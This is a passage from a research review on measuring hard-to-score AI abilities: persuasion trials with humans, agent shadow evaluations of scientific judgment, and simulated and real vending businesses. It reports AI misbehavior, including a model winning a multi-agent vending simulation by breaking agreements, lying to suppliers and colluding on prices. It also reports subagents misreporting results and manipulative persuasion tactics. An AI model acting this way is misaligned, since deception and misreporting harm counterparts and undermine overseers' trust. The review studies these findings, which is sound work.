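where A and B are the two abilities and D is the date. If both abilities correlated with date at 0.71, Epoch AI's overall median of 0.73 would fall to about 0.45. Epoch AI itself warns that a wide range of release dates inflates its figures. METR's time-horizon data, for example, run from a 2019 model to one from 2025, and models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

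Zhu's attempt to measure this effect was inconclusive. Adjusting for release date lowered the main factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the dominant factor in older data on open models was largely a proxy for model size.

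Whether to remove the effect of date depends on the purpose of the monitoring. Someone choosing between two models released in the same month should remove it, because both have the same date. Someone forecasting whether next year's models will be more persuasive can use a shared upward trend, whatever its cause. But the forecast will fail if the cause stops affecting one of the abilities, and that can't be predicted from the correlation.

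A proxy score also can't show the level of another ability unless someone has measured that ability directly. Even if mathematics and persuasion scores correlated perfectly, a monitor could not tell which mathematics score corresponds to a dangerous level of persuasion without running persuasion trials on at least a few models. For code, METR's maintainers supplied this kind of conversion, which showed that the automatic scores greatly overstated performance.

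The most serious weakness is that correlations can only be calculated between abilities that have been scored, so those between mathematics, coding and exam questions provide no direct evidence about unscored abilities. They may also be a biased guide to those abilities, because developers can train models most easily in domains that a program can mark. Other abilities could well follow the general trend less closely.

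### A convincing comparison

A fair test of the proxy argument would measure an ability that no program can check in many models and see how well automatic scores had predicted the results. Ten models would be too few, because a correlation of 0.5 among them would have a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.86, which includes both no relationship and a very strong one. With 30 models and the same correlation, the interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.73.

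At the earlier estimate of $14,000 per model, persuasion trials of 30 models would cost about $420,000, which a large institute could afford. Human verdicts on scientific judgment could come from shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the question of an unpublished study and the researchers who ran the study judge the result.

Researchers should publish their predictions before they see the results of the costly tests, and leave all of those tests out of the data they use to make the predictions. They should also compare the predictions with a simple forecast from release date and model size. If predictions from a mathematics score are no more accurate than that forecast, the score adds nothing to what release date and model size already provide. Another useful safeguard, used by Gevers and Daelemans, is to predict one model family's results from those of all the others, which reduces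 the risk that a pattern merely reflects one developer's habits.

Models released within a few months of each other would provide the cleanest comparison. To study change over time, researchers could test old and new models in the same weeks on similar people, so that shifts in public opinion or judges' standards are not mistaken for AI progress.

Noise in the measurements that a proxy is meant to predict also makes the proxy look worse than it is. If 40% of the variance in persuasion scores came from chance, even a perfect proxy for persuasive ability would have a correlation of only √0.6, or about 0.77, with those scores. Repeating some of the persuasion trials would show how much noise there is.

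Even if automatic scores predicted performance in one domain, they might not do so in others, and the results of at least one laboratory trial have already differed from what test scores suggested. Researchers would also have to compare scores with performance again when training methods change, because a correlation among this year's models partly reflects which abilities their developers chose to work on.

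## What have trials with human participants found about AI persuasion?

A short text conversation with an AI model can change people's political attitudes, and recent models do this better than expert human persuaders. Most of the change fades within months. Trials have also found differences in persuasiveness that model size doesn't explain. The cheaper tests that replace human participants with software often disagree with one another.

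### What each part of a trial costs

A persuasion trial measures attitudes before and after a conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final attitudes between people randomly assigned to a persuader and those in a control group. A follow-up survey weeks or months later measures how much of the effect has lasted.

The first attitude question takes each person about a minute and usually saves more effort than it adds. Random assignment takes almost no extra effort when every persuader is an AI model. It takes much more when the trial includes human persuaders, because both people have to be online at once. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), a person or OpenAI's o3 tried to steer someone else's choice in a game. The researchers collected 413 rounds but could use only 184, partly because players disconnected and partly because many of the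 people being persuaded misjudged their own best option at the start.

Researchers also have to pay the control group, whose members are not exposed to persuasion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) assigned about a fifth of their participants to chat with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling.

To run a follow-up, researchers must pay participants a second time and wait a long time, and some people never return. In their 2026 trials against human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues got follow-up answers from 2,782 of roughly 4,050 people in the attitude experiments. An effect that has faded to 40% of its original size also takes about six times as many people to detect.

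### Training and instructions mattered more than size

The largest trial, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in 2025, tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The average persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, so the benefit of conversation may depend on the design.

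Larger models were more persuasive on the whole, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Among models that companies had trained further with their own methods, however, size had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the general trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both of which probably took at least five times as much computing power to train.

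The team then tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's view most. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The selection step doesn't change the persuading model itself, so its mathematics score would stay the same, and a monitor relying on general benchmarks would have missed the 50% increase in persuasiveness.

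Telling models to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Asking for facts and evidence also made some models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average for all conditions. An AI system checked these claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

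False claims were probably a by-product of making more claims, because telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. Higher accuracy does not necessarily reduce persuasiveness either. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made them about 5 points more accurate without changing their persuasiveness. But listeners can't be relied on to notice errors. In the 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied.

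Telling a model to use information did not make every later model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le gave newer models the same kind of instruction in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) and measured how many more people took the model's side. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. A monitor who had tested GPT-5 only with the best instruction from 2025 would have underestimated its effect by almost half.

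### Did personal data make GPT-4 more persuasive?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on short debates in which 900 participants faced either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received details such as the participant's age or background. When GPT-4 had these details and the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (95% interval about 56% to 72%).

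The result compares GPT-4 with people, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalization, though it is often cited as evidence of it. That requires comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) after finding a calculation error. In the corrected estimate, personalization raises the odds of persuading someone by 49%, but the interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher. The Science trial was far larger and found a small benefit, so personalization probably helps a little in short policy conversations.

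### Newer models against campaign ads and experts

Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. In the first experiment, conversations raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The comparison favors the models somewhat, since the video lasted at most a minute, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

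Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and Grok 4 was generally the least. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 16.7% of participants and Grok 4 10.7%, with a standard error of 1.4 points each. Chen and colleagues note that xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, so a model could do well on the exam without being unusually persuasive. They conclude that gains in general capability are making models more persuasive. Their data support this only weakly, because the two experiments used different participants and arguments, and the newer models did not clearly outperform the older ones.

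The hardest test so far compared six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with 295 human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a tournament to find the most persuasive online workers and recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They offered prizes of up to £1,000 and did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes, in points | Lead of the AI models, in points |
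|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. They tied with the AI only when the researchers slowed it to human speed and limited its messages to about 55 words instead of 294, which reduced its claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver in text, which may matter less in a spoken conversation.

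The AI's advantage over human persuaders shrank with time. After a median of 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' initial effect of 7.3 points was no longer detectable.

### Changing minds and changing behavior

Most trials measure opinions, but people who monitor AI capabilities usually care about what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and email address. Conversations with AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and 19.7 in March 2026. The larger effect in March is not evidence of a trend, because the second experiment also changed the persuasion strategies and some of the petitions.

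The conditions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between attitude change and signing was 0.05. With so few combinations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate link is possible. The results for individual strategies are more informative. Providing facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. A strategy that let the model combine all the techniques did best, at 23.7 points. Attitudes moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. A trial that measures only opinions can therefore miss an AI's ability to mobilize people who already agree.

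Models can also persuade people to donate money. In the final experiment against human experts, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence, while professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

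### Simulated audiences and other substitutes

Evaluators often replace the person being persuaded with another model, which makes a trial fast and cheap. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests, seven of which used a simulated person, on the same 15 models. The average rank correlation between the eight reliable tests was only 0.25, and among the five most capable models it was zero. Seven models came first on at least one test. Repeated runs gave fairly stable rankings, so chance does not explain the disagreement. The comparison included no human trial, but tests that rank models so differently can't all match human results.

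These tests measure willingness as well as ability. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game in which it had to trick its partner into saying a codeword, and scored zero. When told to argue for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its texts. When it did argue for one, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all models. A low score could therefore reassure a monitor about a model that would be highly persuasive without its safeguards.

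Most tests of honest argument had a different weakness, which was that they ranked models in much the same order as general benchmarks did. In one test, a simulated person reported whether its opinion had changed, and the results had a 0.90 correlation with general capability. That test adds little to what a benchmark already measures. But the human trials found no such close relationship between size and persuasiveness among the leading models.

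Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

Model graders agree moderately well with people about how persuasive a text is. In Dementaviciute and colleagues' study, a grader choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed with human verdicts 77% of the time, a kappa of 0.62 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *MA²P* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 between a smaller grader and two computer science students who compared 400 persuasive dialogues. But the people in these comparisons judged how persuasive the texts looked, and nobody measured whether the texts changed their minds. Dementaviciute and colleagues report that agreement with people is strong for methods that score arguments and mixed for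 those that try to measure changes in belief or behavior.

Counting manipulative tactics is another easy measure. Akbulut and colleagues tested it in trials with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies about public policy when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. The trial detected no difference in how effective the two versions were on that subject. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, so a count of such tactics is a poor guide to how well a model persuades.

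A program can also apply formal rules of argument to decide who won a debate. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) compared this method with 9,702 human judgments of British political debates. People rated all nine AI systems above the 13 human debaters, but the systems ranked much lower under the formal rules.

Online debate forums offer a human baseline without a new trial. On Reddit's ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their minds, so evaluators can ask judges to compare AI replies with successful human ones. But the judges are onlookers, and the original poster never reads the AI's reply. Apparently no published study has tested whether this method ranks models in the same order as randomized trials do.

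### From policy chats to fraud and pressure

These trials took place under conditions that are hard to reproduce elsewhere. Researchers paid people to have conversations that typically lasted 7 to 14 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considers it unclear whether people would choose to have them outside a survey. Real audiences may also be more suspicious. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive about economic misconceptions when people had been led to see it as politically biased. Akbulut and colleagues found that results also varied by country, with those in India differing from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

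Average attitude change, which can be used to measure policy persuasion, is a poor measure of the danger of fraud, because a fraudster can lie about who is speaking, contact thousands of people and profit from the few who are most vulnerable. Researchers are also ethically limited in what they can test. Akbulut and colleagues used invented investment funds and food supplements because they could not justify causing real harm.

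None of the main trials tested a long effort to influence a single official or executive, in which someone could spend months building trust and learning what that person wants. The trials used strangers and limited conversations to about ten turns, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate or fade. The trials may therefore overstate AI's effect on a busy public and understate its effect on a carefully chosen target.

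### How old is a result when it appears?

Trials that researchers post online themselves are up to about one model generation old, and journal articles are often one to three generations old, counting each new main model from a developer as a generation.

| Trial | Newest models tested | End of fieldwork | Publication | Generations behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 | By March 2024 | May 2025, journal | About two |
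| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | GPT-4.5, Grok 3 | May 2025 | December 2025, journal | About one |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | March 2026, online | About one |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | April 2026, online | None to one |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human experts | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | May 2026 | June 2026, online | About one |

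The counts are approximate because developers release models at different times and number them differently. An older example is *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, July 2025). According to Chen and colleagues, it tested models based on GPT-3, about three generations behind.

Peer review causes much of the delay. Salvi and colleagues posted *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an early version of their article, 14 months before the journal published it. The other teams posted their results one to four months after fieldwork ended.

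Following up with participants adds a delay that faster publishing can't remove. Automated tests cover much newer models. Dementaviciute and colleagues' October 2026 comparison included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, and none of the human trials in the table tested either model.

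## What is known about scientific judgment and long-term strategy?

In the best-documented test of scientific judgment, AI agents handled the engineering of a research project well but rejected promising ideas on weak evidence and failed to recover from the mistake. Most results on long-term strategy come from simulated businesses, in which recent models make money partly by deceiving their rivals. There is little evidence on either topic, and developers have already replaced most of the models tested.

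Scientific judgment here means choosing questions worth answering, weighing weak evidence, and abandoning unproductive lines of research. Long-term strategy means pursuing a goal for weeks or longer while conditions change and other people or agents respond.

### Why results are a poor guide to decisions

Luck affects whether a research project succeeds, so a single result is weak evidence of the researcher's judgment. Suppose that researchers with good judgment choose directions that succeed 30% of the time, and those with poor judgment choose ones that succeed 15% of the time. An evaluator who starts out thinking an agent is equally likely to have good or poor judgment should put the chance of good judgment at 67% after one success and 45% after one failure. Telling the two groups apart with 80% power would take about 118 projects from each.

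A finished paper also omits the most informative choices. Readers see the question the researchers pursued but not the ones they turned down, and nobody learns where those would have led. Dropping a hopeless project early is good judgment but produces no paper.

Rivals make the result of a strategy even harder to interpret. A shop's profit depends on what its neighbors charge and how they react to its prices, so the same plan can succeed one year and fail the next. An evaluator can rerun a simulated market many times, but not a real one.

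Evaluators can reduce these problems by reading the record of an agent's decisions as well as looking at what it produced.

### Two papers and two rejections

A shadow evaluation uses the question of an unpublished study, so the agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training. The judges are the study's authors, who have spent months on the same question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tried this in the summer of 2026 with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026).

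One paper, from a team that included researchers at AISI, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other, led from the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data. That team wanted a detector that would warn when new data no longer resembled the old. Researchers from each team wrote the question for the agent, without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

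Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend on its own model use, credit for renting processors, and a computer with open internet access. Each could delegate work to subagents and get reviews of its drafts from three outside AI tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
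| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The reviewers criticized both papers for poorly chosen data and experiments and for dense writing. David Africa of AISI called the experiments and methods in the personas paper "bizarre."

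The engineering went much better. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. The research team stepped in only to fix a software fault, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 of the study's collaborators surveyed had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

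The agents also reported their results honestly. They began with claims that would have made more attractive papers and dropped them when experiments failed. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The reviewers found a few minor results interesting, though these did not answer the research questions.

### Where the agents went wrong

Both agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to those the human authors had tried first. They tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and treated weak negative results as decisive. Because they started with their most ambitious idea, they ended up with the least interesting one.

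The personas agent had planned to compare three methods during about 42 hours of exploration. When the first method gave some basic positive results, the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the Toronto author who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

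Good criticism did not help the agents much. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but listed the serious ones alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, yet neither agent started over. Each could have given the question to a subagent without telling it about the failed approach. Both gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool.

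The agents also managed time and money badly. Each spent less than half of its model budget, although it could check the balance and had instructions to use what was left. As the days passed, they also stopped following other instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without review, and one agent never used its paid credit for the best reviewing tool.

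Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the underlying cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into early conclusions. The cause matters for forecasts because better software around the model could remind an agent of its budget and instructions but might not make it much more creative.

The accurate AI reviews suggest one way judgment could improve quickly. If models can recognize bad research better than they can produce good research, developers could use their verdicts as a training reward. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Giving the AI reviewers the human authors' papers as well would test whether they can tell good research from bad.

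### How much can two cases show?

Two rejections are almost no evidence of an agent's success rate. An agent that wrote acceptable papers 78% of the time would fail twice in a row about one time in 20. At a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions, two papers picked at random would both be rejected 56% of the time. The very low scores and the logs are better evidence, because the same kinds of mistakes appeared in both agents' work and in two earlier pilot runs.

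The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher. They were also coauthors of the evaluation. Blind review would avoid these problems, but it is unreliable. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. In blind review, a 2025 workshop scored one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 above its threshold for acceptance, and a major language conference accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, with some human help on the manuscript. A developer can submit many such papers and mention only the successes, so these results don't show how often the systems produce good work.

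*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports an experiment whose core team included people known for thinking it unlikely that AI systems will soon improve themselves into a runaway superintelligence. They acknowledge that this view could have affected the design and their reading of the logs. Their collaborators held more varied views and, before the experiment, gave a median chance of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Kapoor and Narayanan, who were both on the core team, write that they would like people who disagree with them to join it for future studies.

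The design may have made the agents look worse in other ways. They had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed the detector agent toward its sweeping negative claim. The agents had six days while the original authors had months, and no human researchers attempted the questions under the same limit. But more time would probably have changed little, because the agents left so much of their budgets unused and the reviewers objected mainly to their choices.

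The main runs used a single scaffold, the open-source program OpenClaw. A fault in it forced 14 restarts in the detector run and five in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. To check whether the scaffold was to blame, the team repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. That agent found a suitable real-world dataset, an improvement, but again ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. It also had the opposite budget problem, using up its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The failures therefore don't seem to come from one model or one scaffold, though the repeat covered only one question.

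Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5's results may be hard to interpret because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research, so a low score could reflect those limits rather than poor judgment.

The closest thing to a later repeat is the evaluation-design task in METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, in which models produced nothing the staff found useful. This suggests that the weakness lasted into the autumn. But designing an evaluation is only one kind of research task, and the judges were insiders with their own idea of what would be useful.

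### What OpenAI measured in its own research

OpenAI has far more data than any outside evaluator because its researchers give work to agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported how often the agents finish this work without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

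OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If an agent did only these two kinds of work, with those success rates fixed, and monitoring grew from a fifth of its tasks to half, its overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agent.

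The two rates don't fit a simple division between checkable work and judgment. Programmers can test much of the code that runs a model, yet agents did far worse on that code than on monitoring for signs of trouble. The tasks may differ in length and difficulty, so the comparison can't show that monitoring requires less skill.

The method has its own streetlight bias. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Choosing a research direction seldom has a clear outcome within weeks, so such choices would tend to be missing from the figures. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, but any measure of completed tasks would have trouble capturing a decision that takes a year to assess.

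Agents also needed more guidance than the success rates alone suggest. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The report also sorted agents' output using the scheme in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026), which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Very little of the output was high-level planning. Researchers may not trust agents to plan, or may prefer to do it themselves, but a plan is also much shorter than the code that carries it out.

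Interviews with OpenAI's researchers offer more direct evidence about judgment. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop." They credited people with the ideas that were sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights about the first stage of training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These accounts are among the few signs that agents now contribute ideas as well as labor. However, they come from employees describing their own company's product, and an agent can help produce an insight in many ways.

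Academic scientists divide the work in a similar way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring a field, the scientists often asked for suggestions about what to investigate. When developing a particular question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. The study, which OpenAI staff coauthored, does not show whether the model's suggestions were any good.

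### Does success in mathematics show judgment?

In October 2026, OpenAI's unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. This seems hard to reconcile with the failed papers, in which agents a few months earlier could not make headway on two machine learning questions. The October model was newer, but the type of work was also different.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 mathematical problems, mostly with a single prompt. People had already chosen these problems and stated them exactly. The model got some result on 372 of them, or about 9%. That rate is very good when someone can check each proof, because the failures do little harm and nobody has to rely on them. But a research adviser who was right 9% of the time would be useless to anyone who couldn't tell which advice to follow.

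This is a search in which a system tries many candidates and a reliable test rejects the bad ones. The test was not perfect in October. Besides the three manuscripts it withdrew, OpenAI revised 14 others the day after the release and made more corrections later that month, The Rundown AI reports.

Finding a hard proof still takes some judgment, because a mathematician or a model has to guess which approaches are promising and give up on those that fail. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Disproving this established conjecture took more than a routine calculation.

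Mathematics and experimental research differ mainly in how clearly a failure can be diagnosed. A model can find the error in a proof, which rules out that argument. When an experiment on a small dataset finds nothing, the idea may be wrong or the experiment may be too weak, and the agents in the shadow evaluations repeatedly chose the wrong explanation. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how well a model interprets ambiguous results.

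| Evidence | Who set the question? | Who or what checked the result? | Does it show judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | The papers' authors | The same authors, with researchers reading the logs | Yes, mostly poor judgment |
| METR's evaluation-design task | METR, though models chose the content | METR's staff | Yes, poor judgment |
| Research tasks inside OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers | In the September report, an AI classifier | Very little either way |
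| October's mathematics | People | Proof software or expert readers | Some, in the choice of approach to a proof |

None of these studies let an agent choose its own research question from scratch and then measured whether the question was worth asking, though METR's task came closest. Choosing questions may be the most important part of scientific judgment, and there is no good test of it.

Written question sets are a partial substitute. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad-style questions in OpenAI's FrontierScience test and 25% on its open-ended research tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. The gap is consistent with the results of the shadow evaluations, but the research tasks may simply have been harder.

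### Simulated businesses scored by profit

Strategy can be measured more conveniently, in money. In Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent manages stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, and other problems arise. Each run uses many millions of tokens, and a model's score is its average over five runs.

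Repeating the year removes some of the luck that makes real profits hard to interpret, but five runs are few. If two models' results have the same standard deviation across runs, their averages have to differ by about 1.2 standard deviations before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Small gaps on the leaderboard may therefore be due to luck.

In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines on the same simulated San Francisco street. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, which made the test a multi-player game. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold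 below it.

Opus 5 won by similar means. It broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals, and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). A program that scores only the final balance would rate this strategy the best of the three. In a real market, agreements to fix prices are generally illegal, and a business that keeps breaking its word may run out of partners. The simulation ends after a year, so damage to an agent's reputation that would appear later doesn't affect its score.

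The result still matters for monitoring because planning a deception, keeping it consistent and profiting from it are strategic skills, and potentially dangerous ones. But the balance depends on both this skill and a willingness to cheat. A more honest model could plan just as well and score lower, so anyone using Vending-Bench to track strategy has to read the emails as well as the score.

Other games test whether agents learn from experience. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI study in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game 30 times and could keep notes on what they had learned. None improved. This resembles the shadow evaluations, in which agents received plenty of feedback and did not change course. Early agents had more basic trouble. Kapoor and colleagues recount that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in one place for nearly 80 hours when Anthropic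 had it play the video game Pokémon Red in February 2025.

### Real shops and open-ended goals

Simulated customers behave as their programmers expect. Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend in June 2025 to test whether the simulation results would carry over to the physical world. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. It could find suppliers, take requests and set prices, but it lost money. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) attributes the loss to accumulated mistakes and to discounts that customers could exploit.

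A second phase went better, and Anthropic reported a profit each week, but journalists at the Wall Street Journal still talked the agent into giving everything away. Anthropic had changed the model, the instructions, the tools and the division of roles at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from a better model. To track progress, a monitor would have to change only one of these at a time, which is difficult in a working shop.

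In the third phase, an agent called Luna runs the San Francisco shop with the three-year lease and can hire people and design the brand. Such work is hard to score, as another of the company's retail agents, Mona, illustrates. The news aggregator Distill Intelligence lists sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor by Mona and says the agent accepted a loss on an event in return for publicity. That might be a shrewd investment or an excuse for a bad deal. The shop's accounts record the loss immediately, while any benefit from the publicity would come later and be hard to separate from everything else that brings in customers.

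The AI Village, run by AI Digest since April 2025, has no single measure of success. Several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and work toward goals such as raising money for charity, organizing events or attracting newsletter subscribers. In 2025, they often invented facts, misjudged their own progress and got stuck in unproductive loops. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents from late 2025 were notably better. In a 2026 experiment in which agents trained a model, poor choice of data was one of the main failures, as it was in the shadow evaluations.

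These projects let people watch agents deal with surprises that nobody put into a simulation. They are poorly suited to measuring trends, though, because the goals, the agents and the amount of help keep changing. Donations and subscriber counts are easy to record, but they also depend on public curiosity about a project run by AI.

### Long tasks that a program can score

The length of a task and the difficulty of scoring it are separate problems. Vending-Bench covers a simulated year, but a program can score it by reading a bank balance. METR's evaluation-design task had no answer key, so it would have needed human judges whatever its length.

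| | A program can score it | People have to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Short | A competition mathematics question | The strength of a philosophical argument |
| Long | A year in Vending-Bench; rebuilding a large program in MirrorCode | A research paper on an open question; a new brand for a shop |

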